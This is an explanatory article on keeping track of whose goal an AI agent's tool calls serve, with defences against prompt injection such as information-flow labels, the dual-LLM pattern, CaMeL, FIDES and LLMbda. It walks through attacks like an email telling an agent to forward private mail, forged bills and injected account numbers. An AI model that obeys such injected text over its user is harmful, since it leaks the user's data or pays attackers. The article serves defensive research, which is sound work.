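# How AI agents can keep track of whose goal each planned step serves

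## Acting for one person while reading text written by others

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task for someone. A language model chooses the actions, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file, booking a hotel or moving money, and ordinary software performs them. Developers call the functions behind these actions tools, and a model's request to run one is a tool call. The agent works with its user's accounts and permissions, but much of what it reads comes from other people, such as those who send emails, write web pages or issue invoices. Any of them can write a sentence that looks like an instruction. Keeping track of whose goal each step serves means being able to tell whether the agent makes each tool call for its user or for one of those other writers.

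### The agent loop

Nearly all such agents run the same loop. A developer writes standing instructions, known as the system message, and the user types a request. The application sends both to the model, together with a description of each available tool. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to open a certain file. If it outputs a tool call, the application runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model produces an answer for the user. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe this loop in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* and stress that the model only requests a call, while the application controls whether the call runs. The application can therefore check a step before carrying it out.

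Every message in the conversation has a role: system, user, assistant (the model's own output) or tool (a result returned from outside). Before each query, the software joins all the messages into a single string, with short tags marking where each role begins and ends. The model then predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from everything before it. The user's request and a stranger's email are therefore part of the same text, and only the tags distinguish them.

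Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, which programmers fixed with parameterised queries. In these queries, the database engine never interprets a supplied value as a command. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent, because they have no separate category for instructions, "only ever 'next token'".

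Developers do train models to respect the tags. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well that works by training simple classifiers on several models' internal activations. They used identical web text wrapped in different role tags, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. Then they ran the classifiers on an ordinary conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025. Passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. When the researchers removed all the tags and wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, the same passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text, because the way the text sounded affected the model's activations more than its tag did.

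Attempts to trick an agent also succeed more often when the model confuses roles more. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out, Ye and colleagues found that 2% succeeded when the classifiers measured the least role confusion and 70% when they measured the most. Newer models may separate the roles better than these did, but the loop itself does not enforce the separation.

### Prompt injection, principals and provenance

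Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads text written by someone else and obeys it as if its user had written it. The term dates from 2022. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it. Security writers call this indirect prompt injection because the candidate has no access to the system and waits for it to fetch the text. They often describe the agent as a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

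The definition depends on who counts as a principal, meaning a person or organisation whose instructions an agent may have reason to follow. Anthropic lists the principals of its Claude models as Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products on the models, and the end users. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the tools. The broader sense helps trace who passed authority to whom, but a tool such as a payment service has no goals of its own, and even in the five-layer scheme legitimate authority begins with the human. The narrower sense is better for working out whose goal a step serves. It excludes the sender of an unsolicited email, even if the email sounds official.

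Provenance is the record of where a value, instruction or step came from and what it was derived from. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, that an ordinary log may show an agent fetching a web page and later calling an email tool without showing whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning.

### Seven steps

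For example, a user might type, "Read this month's bills, pay what is due, and send a summary to my manager." Some bills are in a folder and others arrive by email. One bill, from the firm that cleans the office, gives an amount, a due date and the account to pay. A stranger has also sent an email with the subject line "Invoice", but it contains a request to send the user's private mail to an outside address, and no invoice.

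Six steps complete the user's task, and a seventh would do what the stranger wants. The model may or may not propose that seventh step. For each step, a record could hold four separate facts: which goal the step serves, who authorised it, what influenced the choice of it, and where its arguments came from (the values a tool call carries, such as a recipient or an amount).

| Step | Goal it serves | Who authorised it | What influenced the choice | Where the arguments came from |
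|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the folder and mailbox for this month's bills | The user's | The user | The request | The request |
| 2. Open the cleaning firm's bill | The user's | The user | The request and the search results | The search results |
| 3. Open the email headed "Invoice" | The user's | The user | The request and the stranger's subject line | The search results |
| 4. Pay the cleaning firm | The user's | The user | The request and the due date on the bill | Amount and account: the bill |
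| 5. Look up the manager's address | The user's | The user | The request | The request |
| 6. Email the summary to the manager | The user's | The user | The request | Address: the company directory. Text: the model, from the bills |
| 7. Forward private mail to the stranger | The stranger's | Nobody | The stranger's email | Address: the stranger's email. Content: the user's mailbox |

These four columns record different things, as step 4 shows. The account number comes from text that an outsider wrote, and the user may never have seen it. The goal and the authority are still the user's, because the user asked the agent to pay what is due, and a bill is where one finds that out.

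In both the payment and step 7, the agent copied a destination that an outsider had written. A rule against acting on destinations from outside text would prevent the mail theft, but it would also prevent the payment to the cleaners. The difference is that the user asked for payments but never asked for any forwarding. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) makes the same distinction with the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. A search result that supplies the report's file name fills in a detail of a task the user has already authorized. An instruction in the same result to send a second copy to another address would, if followed, go beyond what the user authorized. In the paper's formal terms, that outside text induced a call does not imply that the user permits it.

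The columns can also disagree in the opposite way, when a trusted source supplies a wrong value. Suppose the company directory is out of date and step 6 sends the summary to the user's former manager. The directory is a trusted source and no outsider has interfered, but the user did not authorise that recipient. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, call such a value trusted but unauthorised. They built 50 test cases of this kind, and a check that looked only at sources let all 50 through. This was almost inevitable, because the test set was designed so that every wrong value came from trusted material. The result shows that source checks can miss this kind of error, but not how often real agents make it.

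Step 3 is a milder case. The stranger influenced it by choosing a subject line to get the agent to open the email, but opening it was still right for a user who wants to know about bills. Outside influence on an agent's choices is normal, and by itself it is poor evidence that something has gone wrong.

The table cannot settle whose goal a payment serves when the bill is forged. Suppose someone copies the cleaning firm's letterhead, changes the account number and sends the forgery, and the agent pays it. A record kept during the run would have the same entries as the row for step 4. The entry for the arguments would be accurate, because the account number did come from the bill, but the entry in the first column would be wrong, because the payment would serve the forger's goal. Whether the user authorised the payment depends on what the phrase "what is due" covers. It might mean bills from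 firms the user already pays, or anything in the folder that looks like a bill, and most users will not have thought about it before typing the request.

### Recording the facts separately

Several designs from 2026 already give some of these facts their own fields. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which each action comes with entries for who proposes it, its purpose, the operation it performs, where the data goes, what kind of data it is, and which channel influenced it. The software compares the first five with what the user granted. The influence entry is for auditing and never counts as permission.

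*ToolFence* (2026) uses a controller to tag every argument as coming from the user, a named tool or the model. A second model judges each call and is instructed to deny any that serves a goal the user did not request. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) keeps a more elaborate record of goals. An agent may set itself new subgoals, but each must connect to a graph whose root is a single task approved by a single principal. Surapani and colleagues draw on access control theory to separate authority from the origin of content in a similar way. They keep one graph of who holds authority and who passed it on, and another of where content came from and where it may go. A system should consult both graphs when a tool call is made.

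The table was easy to fill in because the story is invented and everyone's motives are known. This is harder in a running system, and some columns are much harder than others. According to Wang and colleagues, the software around the model can log directly which inputs a call used and which call produced an output. But even a more detailed log would not show dependence, such as whether the stranger's email changed the payment in step 4. To find that out, someone has to rerun the step without the email or track the flow of information through the run. A person or another model has to judge whether a piece of evidence justifies a step.

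The influence column becomes less informative as the run goes on. After the agent opens the stranger's email in step 3, the email is part of the text the model uses to choose steps 4, 5 and 6. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommends assuming that anyone who gets text in front of the model controls everything it outputs afterwards, including tool calls. This is a sound assumption for a defender, and systems that attach labels to data apply it automatically. But taken literally, it adds the stranger to the influence column for every step after the third, so the column no longer distinguishes paying the cleaners from forwarding the mail.

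### What the attacker can and cannot do

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do. The usual one for agents is narrow. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the developer's system message, the model and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. The attacker can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources, and can observe the effects of some tool calls. For the user with the bills, this means an attacker may write the email, and perhaps a bill, but cannot alter the request or the payment tool's description. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* makes nearly the same assumptions and adds a strict test of success, under which an attack counts only if a call takes effect in the outside world without the user's authority. The attack therefore fails if the agent reads the stranger's email and drafts step 7 but the call is refused.

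Some threat models are broader. Tran-Truong and colleagues let the attacker write into memory that several agents share and into the messages agents send one another. Ameur and colleagues include wrong values that appear without an attacker. The narrow version leaves out dishonest users and poisoned tool descriptions. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* also excludes the user who tells an agent to carry out whatever instructions some outside text contains, since that user has handed the decision to the text. "Pay what is due" hands over a small part of the decision, because the bill can set the amount and the account but can't change the kind of action.

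### AgentDojo and its two measures

Researchers have tested most of the defences in this field on AgentDojo, a benchmark from ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four simulated environments with made-up data and working tools: an office workspace with email, calendar and files, a Slack messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. The first version had 97 user tasks, some needing as many as 18 chained tool calls, and 27 injection tasks, which are goals an attacker might have. In one banking task, which is close to step 4, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a named text file. One of the workspace attacks is close to step 7, since the attacker wants the agent to send a security code from the user's mail to an outside address.

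Within each environment, the researchers paired every user task with every injection task and placed the attacker's text where the agent would encounter it. That produced 629 test cases. The benchmark has since grown. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, lists 14 injection tasks for the workspace environment, up from 6 in the original, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports a current total of more than 900 pairings.

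Debenedetti and colleagues report two main measures. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes correctly, measured both without attacks and under attack. A task under attack counts as solved only if the agent also avoids harmful side effects. Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. For both measures, short programs check the agent's output and the state of the simulated environment, for example whether money was transferred. The researchers chose not to use a language model as judge because a good injection might fool the judge too.

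Task completion rate and attack success rate have to be read together, because an agent that refuses every tool call has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. On the original AgentDojo leaderboard, GPT-4o in mid-2024 solved 69% of tasks without attacks and 50% under attack, while attackers reached their goal in 48% of cases. By February 2025, the attack success rate was down to 7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models have since been superseded. *AgentDyn* (2026), which calls AgentDojo the most prevalent benchmark of agent security, reports that defences built around the model rather than into it have now reached attack success rates near zero.

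At rates that low, scoring errors can distort the results. When Costa and colleagues switched on strict checks for a simple agent, AgentDojo still reported 20 successful injections, but after reviewing them by hand, they concluded that none had succeeded. The benchmark had counted calls that the checks blocked, actions that their policy allowed, and cases where the attacker changed only the wording of an answer. The scoring programs also check outcomes but not provenance, so an agent that pays the right account gets full marks for utility even if it took the account number from a stranger's email that happened to contain it.

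## Labelling data by its source and passing the labels on

While an agent runs, its software can track where data came from by labelling each piece as it arrives. The label records how far the source can be trusted or who may read the data, and the software passes it on to everything computed from that data. Programmers call this taint tracking. If the software also blocks actions based on the labels of their inputs, it is called information-flow control. For both techniques, the software only has to know who could have written an email, not judge whether it looks malicious.

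### Lattices and joins

Information-flow control comes from military computing in the 1970s. Operating systems could already restrict who could open a file, but they did not track the information afterwards, so a program with access to a secret file could copy it into a public one. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) proposed assigning every file, variable and user to a security class and specifying which classes information may flow between. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that these rules forbid.

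Denning argued that consistent rules must let information flow from class A to class C if it may flow from A to B and from B to C. Otherwise, a program could still make the forbidden transfer in two permitted steps. She also showed that data computed from several sources belongs in the lowest class that all the sources may flow into, which she called the join of their classes. A finite set of classes ordered in this way, with a join for every pair and a lowest class at the bottom, is a lattice. With this structure, any sequence of secure operations is also secure, so software can check operations one at a time.

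The smallest useful lattice for confidentiality has two classes, public and secret. Public data may flow into secret data but not the reverse, and the join of the two is secret.

Integrity, which concerns who could have tampered with the data, needs a separate lattice. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which K. J. Biba wrote for the US Air Force, gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many programs need to read it, but hardly anyone should be able to change it, because logistics programs depend on it in an emergency. A single security level cannot express both requirements. For agents, Costa and colleagues use an integrity lattice with two classes, trusted and untrusted. Data may flow from trusted to untrusted but not the reverse, and the join of the two is untrusted, so one untrusted sentence makes a whole document untrusted.

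A label can also be a set of people. Suppose the agent in the bills example writes a paragraph using an entry in the company directory and an email from the cleaning firm:

| Label | Company directory | Cleaning firm's email | Paragraph using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Possible writers | {IT department} | {cleaning firm} | {IT department, cleaning firm} |
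| Permitted readers | {user, manager} | {user, cleaning firm} | {user} |

If a paragraph draws on two sources, anyone who could write to either source could have shaped it, so the join of two writer sets is their union. A reader of the paragraph may learn about both sources and needs permission to read both, so the join of two reader sets is their intersection. Costa and colleagues combine integrity and confidentiality in one label, such as (untrusted, {user}).

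In Biba's report, a running program can also have a label of its own. Under the report's low-water mark policy, a program's integrity level falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. From then on, the program may change only objects at that level or below. Biba proved that no chain of reads and writes, through any number of programs, can then carry information from one object into another of higher integrity. A serious drawback, according to MITRE's report, is that a program can "sabotage (inadvertently) its own processing" by reading something that makes the objects it needs inaccessible, and the only way to recover is to restart the program.

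### The loop with labels

An agent has the same problem when its software labels the conversation. Costa and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, built a planner called FIDES, a planner being the part of an agent that chooses the next tool call. FIDES hides untrusted text from the model by storing it in variables. The researchers also describe a simpler "basic planner" that shows the model everything, and the label tracking is easiest to follow there:

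1. The system message and the user's request start with the lowest label, trusted and public.
2. The planner adds the newest message to the conversation and joins the message's label to the label of the conversation as a whole.
3. If the newest message came from the user or a tool, the software sends the conversation to the model. The model's reply gets the conversation's label.
4. If the reply is a tool call, the call and each of its arguments get the reply's label. The software checks the call against a policy and runs the tool only if the call passes.
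5. The tool's result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data that the tool read. Anything the tool wrote gets the same label. The result is now the newest message, and the planner adds it to the conversation as before.
6. If the reply is an answer to the user, the loop ends. The answer keeps its label, so an interface could warn the user that it draws on untrusted text.

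Tools label the data they fetch. A tool can put one label on its whole result or label each field separately. With separate labels, a message's timestamp might be marked as trusted and its body as untrusted.

The rule for the model's reply is the crudest part of this scheme. It follows Willison's cautious advice to assume that any text the model has read may have shaped its output. The conversation's label therefore rises quickly and never comes down, which matters more in longer tasks. Some researchers try to identify which messages influenced a reply, which would justify a lower label.

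Labels on stored data can build up too. Biba considered a version of the low-water mark policy in which a program may write to any object, but doing so lowers the object's integrity to the program's level. Carelessly written programs would eventually lower every object to the lowest level. The policy would also reveal improper changes without preventing them.

### Two policies and the seven steps

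Labels have no effect until a policy uses them. Costa and colleagues describe one policy for integrity and one for confidentiality. The integrity policy covers sensitive actions, meaning tool calls that change something outside the agent or send data out. It allows such a call only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The confidentiality policy allows the agent to send data only if every recipient, such as an email addressee or a member of a group chat, is in the data's set of permitted readers.

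The reader policy alone does not stop prompt injection, because untrusted text can still cause a tool call. It limits the damage by keeping data away from people without permission to read it. The integrity policy alone would let the agent send private data to someone new only if no untrusted text had entered the conversation, in which case the user probably intended it.

The bills example shows how the two policies work together. Suppose the cleaning firm's bill arrived by email and that, as in Costa and colleagues' tests, an email's permitted readers are its sender and recipients.

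| Step | Label on the call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the folder and mailbox | Trusted, everyone | Runs and returns a list labelled (untrusted, {user}) |
| 2. Open the cleaning firm's bill | Untrusted, {user} | Runs, because reading is not a sensitive action |
| 3. Open the email headed "Invoice" | Untrusted, {user} | Runs for the same reason |
| 4. Pay the cleaning firm | Untrusted, {user} | The integrity policy blocks it |
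| 5. Look up the manager's address | Untrusted, {user} | Runs |
| 6. Email the summary to the manager | Untrusted, {user} | Both policies block it |
| 7. Forward private mail to the stranger | Untrusted, {user} | Both policies block it |

The conversation becomes untrusted at step 1, before the agent opens any email, because the search results include subject lines that outsiders wrote. If the software treated subject lines as trusted, the conversation would become untrusted at step 2, when the agent reads the bill. Either way, the integrity policy blocks the payment at step 4, and would do so even if the stranger had never written. In the version that Costa and colleagues tested, the software reports the refusal to the model in place of the tool's result, so the agent can continue with the rest of the task and tell the user that it could not pay.

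The policies prevent the mail theft in step 7 and would also prevent a payment to someone who had forged the bill. But the software also blocks the payment to the cleaners, because the payment has the same label as the theft and the label records possible outside influence, not what the user asked for.

### What the checks cost

Costa and colleagues tested policy checks on AgentDojo in 2025, using GPT-4o. They used a version of the attack that had worked best against that model, in which the injected text refers to the agent's own tools and asks for particular calls. The basic planner allowed 152 successful injections without the checks and none with them. The figure of 152 excludes cases that the benchmark scored wrongly.

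The table gives the share of user tasks that the basic planner completed when there was no attack, averaged over five runs. It includes o1, an OpenAI model of the time that was better at reasoning.

| Environment | GPT-4o, no checks | GPT-4o, with checks | o1, no checks | o1, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 70.0% | 48.0% |
| Travel agency | 70.0% | 73.0% | 82.0% | 75.0% |
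| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 96.2% | 37.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 87.6% | 17.1% |

Newer models would probably hit the same limit on the banking tasks. With the checks on, GPT-4o and o1 completed the same share of banking tasks, and o1 did slightly worse than GPT-4o on the Slack tasks. A better model cannot complete a task if the policy forbids a call that the task requires. The checks affected the travel tasks much less because many of them use tools that the policies allow in untrusted conversations, as long as no data reaches the wrong reader.

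With GPT-4o and the checks on, the planner completed 37.5% of banking tasks both with and without attacks. Attacks made little difference there because the checks had already ruled out most of the tasks. In Slack, attacks lowered the completion rate from 20.0% to 9.5%.

These results come from somewhat looser policies than the two in the bills example. A payment required only that the call itself be trusted, whatever the labels on its arguments. This makes no difference to the basic planner, because its calls and arguments always have the same label. The agent could send emails and Slack messages that met either the reader policy or the integrity policy. A message with an untrusted link counted as failing the reader policy, because links can leak data over the web. Under these rules the agent still could not pay the cleaners or send the summary to the manager.

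The zero also depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. AgentDojo's data comes without any, so they labelled a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. They therefore knew every place an attack could appear, which nobody knows in a real deployment. Someone deploying an agent has to decide which sources to trust, and an attack through a source wrongly labelled as trusted would pass the integrity check. Some evidence can inform that decision. For example, mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, and outsiders cannot alter some system-generated timestamps.

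### Explicit secrecy and noninterference

A test on a benchmark covers only the attacks in the benchmark. To guarantee more, researchers define a property and prove that the system always has it. One of the strongest such properties is noninterference, which *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined for computers with many users. One group of users does not interfere with a second group if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. More precisely, deleting the first group's commands from any sequence of commands must leave the second group's output unchanged. For example, suppose the first group can create a file that does not exist at the start. If the group does not interfere with a particular user, the system must always report to that user that the file does not exist, even after the group has created it.

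For labelled data, noninterference means that changing secret inputs never changes anything public. For integrity, it means that changing untrusted inputs never changes anything that ends up labelled trusted.

Ordinary taint tracking guarantees less than this. *Explicit Secrecy*, by Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, precisely defines the property that taint tracking enforces. Take the exact sequence of operations that a program performed in one run. Explicit secrecy requires that if those operations are applied to two sets of stored data that differ only in their secrets, the two results contain the same public data. The definition doesn't account for the possibility that different secrets would have led the program to perform different operations. According to *We are Family*, by Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld, tainting tracks only data flows, while full information-flow control also tracks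 control flows, in which data affects what a program does next.

Suppose an agent reads a confidential sales figure and then refreshes a public web page only if the figure is high. The request contains no part of the figure, but a site owner who knows how the agent behaves can infer from the visit that the figure was high. This leak violates noninterference but not explicit secrecy.

Costa and colleagues proved that their loop can enforce explicit secrecy, treating the model as a fixed function that always gives the same reply to the same conversation. They considered noninterference too restrictive in practice because, in their view, it would effectively ban every tool call that could affect public data once the agent had called a tool that might read something secret. Under explicit secrecy, someone who can watch the sequence of tool calls may still learn a limited amount about the secrets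 behind it.

### The assignment that never happens

Denning had already distinguished these two kinds of flow in 1976. An explicit flow occurs when a program copies or computes with a value, and an implicit flow occurs when a value determines whether the program performs some other operation.

A tracker can catch many implicit flows by labelling the program's current position as well as its data. In the 1970s, J. S. Fenton designed an abstract machine for this, the Data Mark Machine, which attaches a label to the program counter, the record of which instruction the program has reached. While the program is inside a conditional statement, everything it writes also receives the condition's label. For example, if a program writes to a file because a secret value is true, the file is labelled secret.

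Fenton also found a short program that defeats this method when labels change during the run. The variable a is secret, and b and c start out public:

1. Set b and c to false.
2. If a is false, set c to true.
3. If c is false, set b to true.

There are only two possible runs:

| Line | When a is true | When a is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b and c are false and public | b and c are false and public |
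| 2 | The program skips the assignment, so c stays false and public | c becomes true and secret |
| 3 | c is false, so b becomes true and stays public | The program skips the assignment, so b stays false and public |
| Result | b is true and public | b is false and public |

In both runs, b ends up equal to the secret but has a public label. The tracker correctly labelled every assignment that ran, but it missed the information in the one that the program skipped. When a is true, c is still false after line 2. That reveals the value of a, but the tracker had no assignment to label as secret.

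Denning's solution was to analyse the program before running it. A compiler can detect that line 2 might change c and insert an instruction that makes c secret whether or not the assignment happens. This is harder for an agent whose model writes new code during the run. Another solution is to stop the program whenever it is about to change something public because of a secret condition. Fenton's program would stop at line 2 if a is false.

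Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found the same flaw in the code of CaMeL, a recent defence for agents in which the model writes its plan as a program. They also show that a conversation with a model can take the place of the variable c. In their example, a program tells the model to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, the program next tells the model to set x to true. It then asks for x. If the conversation kept its public label when the program skipped the middle message, the answer would reveal the secret. Their system, LLMbda, prevents this by stopping the program when it tries to send that message.

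### Why retrying leaks more

Stopping the program also reveals information about the secret, because whether the program stops depends on it. One run may leak only one yes-or-no answer, and most information-flow systems allow this.

The leak becomes serious when ordinary software outside the tracked part detects the failure and runs the program again. Labels do not reach that software, so each attempt starts as though nothing secret had influenced the decision to retry. An attacker who can influence the attempts can ask a different yes-or-no question each time. Fourteen answers are enough to identify a four-digit PIN, because they distinguish 16,384 possibilities and there are only 10,000 PINs. Garby and colleagues also found an untracked retry loop in CaMeL.

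Denning described a similar trick in 1976. A program with access to a secret number x could deliberately commit x security violations, and the program's owner could count them in the record of aborted operations.

### A proof for every program

LLMbda is a small programming language for writing agents. Its programs can send messages to a model, run the replies as code, and copy or clear the conversation. Every value has a label, and so does the program's current position. Garby and colleagues wrote LLMbda's interpreter in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They then proved a form of noninterference for every LLMbda program.

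Garby and colleagues' theorem compares two starting situations that differ only in data that a given observer is not allowed to see. A model's replies are partly random, so each situation leads to a range of outcomes with different probabilities. If the program always finishes in both situations, the observer's chance of seeing any particular outcome is the same in both. If some runs stop before finishing or go on forever, the probabilities can differ. The gap is measured by adding up the differences in the probability of each outcome and halving the total. It is never larger than the average of the two situations' probabilities of not finishing. For example, if the program always finishes in one situation and fails to finish 10% of the time in the other, the gap is at most 5 percentage points.

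The theorem also covers integrity. If the observer sees only trusted data, the two situations can differ in the text an attacker wrote. When the program always finishes, that text cannot change the probability of any result labelled trusted.

The proof uses a modified version of the language that replaces a computation with an empty placeholder as soon as its label becomes too high for the observer. The modified program never uses the hidden data, so it behaves identically in both situations. It also produces every outcome visible to the observer at least as often as the real program does. The real program's probabilities for these outcomes therefore cannot exceed the modified program's in either situation, though they can be lower because some runs do not finish. This limits how much the real program's probabilities can differ between the two situations.

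The theorem holds even when the program runs code that the model wrote under an attacker's influence, and it does not require the model to behave well. It does assume that each reply is a random draw whose probabilities depend only on the conversation so far, which would not be true of a model service that kept its own memory between calls. It also assumes that the developer labels the sources correctly and puts checks in front of the sensitive tools. As a simplification, it treats all data sources as part of the program. In their tests, Garby and colleagues wrote the bank's tools in LLMbda itself, and they list the lack of a general way to connect outside tools and data as a limitation.

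Noninterference may be less restrictive than Costa and colleagues feared. With LLMbda's tracking always on, Garby and colleagues' agent completed more than half of AgentDojo's banking tasks with every model they tried. However, that agent writes its plan before it reads any outside data, which avoids much of the restriction. The result doesn't show how well an agent would do if it had to read outside data before deciding what to do.

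The integrity guarantee also applies in full only to programs that never endorse data, meaning that they never deliberately treat untrusted data as trusted. If a program does endorse data, Garby and colleagues' proof still shows that secrets are protected, but an attacker may be able to influence the endorsed data. In the bills example, the account number comes from an email, so a payment tool that accepts only trusted arguments would not pay the cleaners unless the plan endorsed that number.

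## Planning without reading untrusted text

Label checks block many harmless steps because the basic planner reads everything its tools return. If the model that chooses the steps never reads untrusted text, that text cannot influence its choice, and its tool calls can keep their trusted label. Another part of the agent then has to read the untrusted text.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the steps and calls the tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and developers should expect that it might "go rogue at any moment". Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes results between the two models as named variables. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the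 agent works like this:

1. The privileged model asks for the latest email and names the result VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores its text under that name, without showing the text to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and sends the request to the quarantined model.
5. The controller stores the answer as VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
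6. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name VAR2, and the controller fills in the summary before showing the reply to the user.

An instruction in the email therefore reaches only a model that cannot call tools. In the bills example, the quarantined model might read the stranger's request for the user's private mail, but it cannot send any. The split also makes the record of influences more useful. Because the planner sees only variable names, the choice of each step still traces back to the user's request, even after the agent has fetched the stranger's email.

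Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake removes the protection if it lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. The user can still fall for a trick in the summary. In one attack Willison imagines, the injected text makes the quarantined model encode the private text it was given and add instructions for the user to paste the result into a website to get a funny picture.

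### CaMeL's plan as a program

Willison's privileged model can plan one step at a time. In CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, the privileged model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan in advance as a computer program. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the program uses a restricted version of Python, which language models already write well. A custom interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. The program can call the quarantined model like any other function and specify the form of the answer, such as an email address.

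For the bills example, the program might contain these instructions:

1. Fetch the files in the bills folder and this month's emails.
2. For each one, ask the quarantined model whether it is a bill and, if so, what the amount, due date and account number are.
3. If it is a bill and payment is due, pay that amount to that account.
4. Ask the quarantined model to summarise the bills.
5. Look up the manager's address in the company directory.
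6. Email the summary to that address.

The number of payments depends on what the agent finds, but no line of the program forwards mail, so nothing in an email can make the interpreter forward it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) also describes a simpler version, in which the plan is a fixed list of tool calls. Given the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", the agent would commit to reading the calendar and then emailing John Doe. Unlike such a list, a program can contain loops, conditions and calls to the quarantined model.

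CaMeL is slow, which *ToolFence* attributes to writing the program, regenerating it after errors, interpreting it and making extra calls to the quarantined model. But splitting the work between two models has a privacy benefit. A small quarantined model on the user's own machine could extract an amount from a bill, since that is easier than planning. The company that hosts the privileged model would then see the request but none of the user's mail.

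### False content in a planned step

The stranger can still profit from the six-line program. Suppose the email headed "Invoice" contains an instruction for the quarantined model to report an overdue bill, along with the stranger's account number. When the interpreter reaches line 3, it follows the plan exactly but uses these false values, so it pays the stranger.

Google DeepMind researchers objected that Willison's pattern still lets an attacker change the data used in a planned step. In their example, a user asks the agent to send Bob a document he requested, and Bob's email address is in a file of meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different one. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker without having read the injected text. The interpreter in their system, CaMeL, therefore also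 tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the tags before a tool runs.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two guarantees. Control flow integrity means that the planner alone determines which functions run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow security means that untrusted data cannot manipulate the arguments of those functions or the values that determine which branch runs. Separating the planner from the model that reads untrusted text provides control flow integrity but not data flow security.

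The harm false content can do depends on which arguments the plan fills from untrusted text. With John Doe's schedule, text in the calendar can change the body of the email but not its recipient. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026) gives the opposite case. Its program writes the subject and body itself and asks a quarantined model only for the sender's address, so an injection cannot change the message but might redirect it. The address keeps its untrusted label, so a policy could block the call.

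*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses a proof assistant to analyse what an agent that plans without reading untrusted text can leak. Noninterference, which requires that private data never affect what an attacker can observe, would forbid many useful agents, such as one that sends the user's availability to anyone who asks for a meeting. The paper instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and checks but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is "relatively secure" if an injection lets the attacker distinguish two possible versions of the user's data only when the reference agent would also have let them do so.

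One of Dongol's agents reads a user's private notes and an email from the attacker, asks the quarantined model to write a reply using both, and sends the reply to the attacker. An honest reply would depend only on the email. But an injected instruction can make the quarantined model quote the notes in the reply, which the agent then sends as planned. The plan could have avoided this leak by giving the quarantined model only the email.

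Labels also stop this leak. If the software marks the notes as private, the reply is private too, and a check blocks it however the quarantined model behaves. But the check also blocks the legitimate reply. Labels that follow only data also don't stop leaks through branching. Dongol gives a plan that sends the attacker 1 or 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public, so the check allows them, but an injection can make the answer depend on the notes. Denning described this kind of leak, called an implicit flow, in 1976.

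These results concern one agent at a time, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines injections that cross from one agent to another.

### What FIDES hides

A planner that sees only variable names also misses harmless information that could help it. FIDES, a planner from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, therefore hides data selectively. When a tool returns a result, the software compares the label on each part with the label on the conversation. If showing a part would make the conversation less trusted, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Otherwise, the planner sees the part itself. The conversation's label therefore stays the same when a result arrives.

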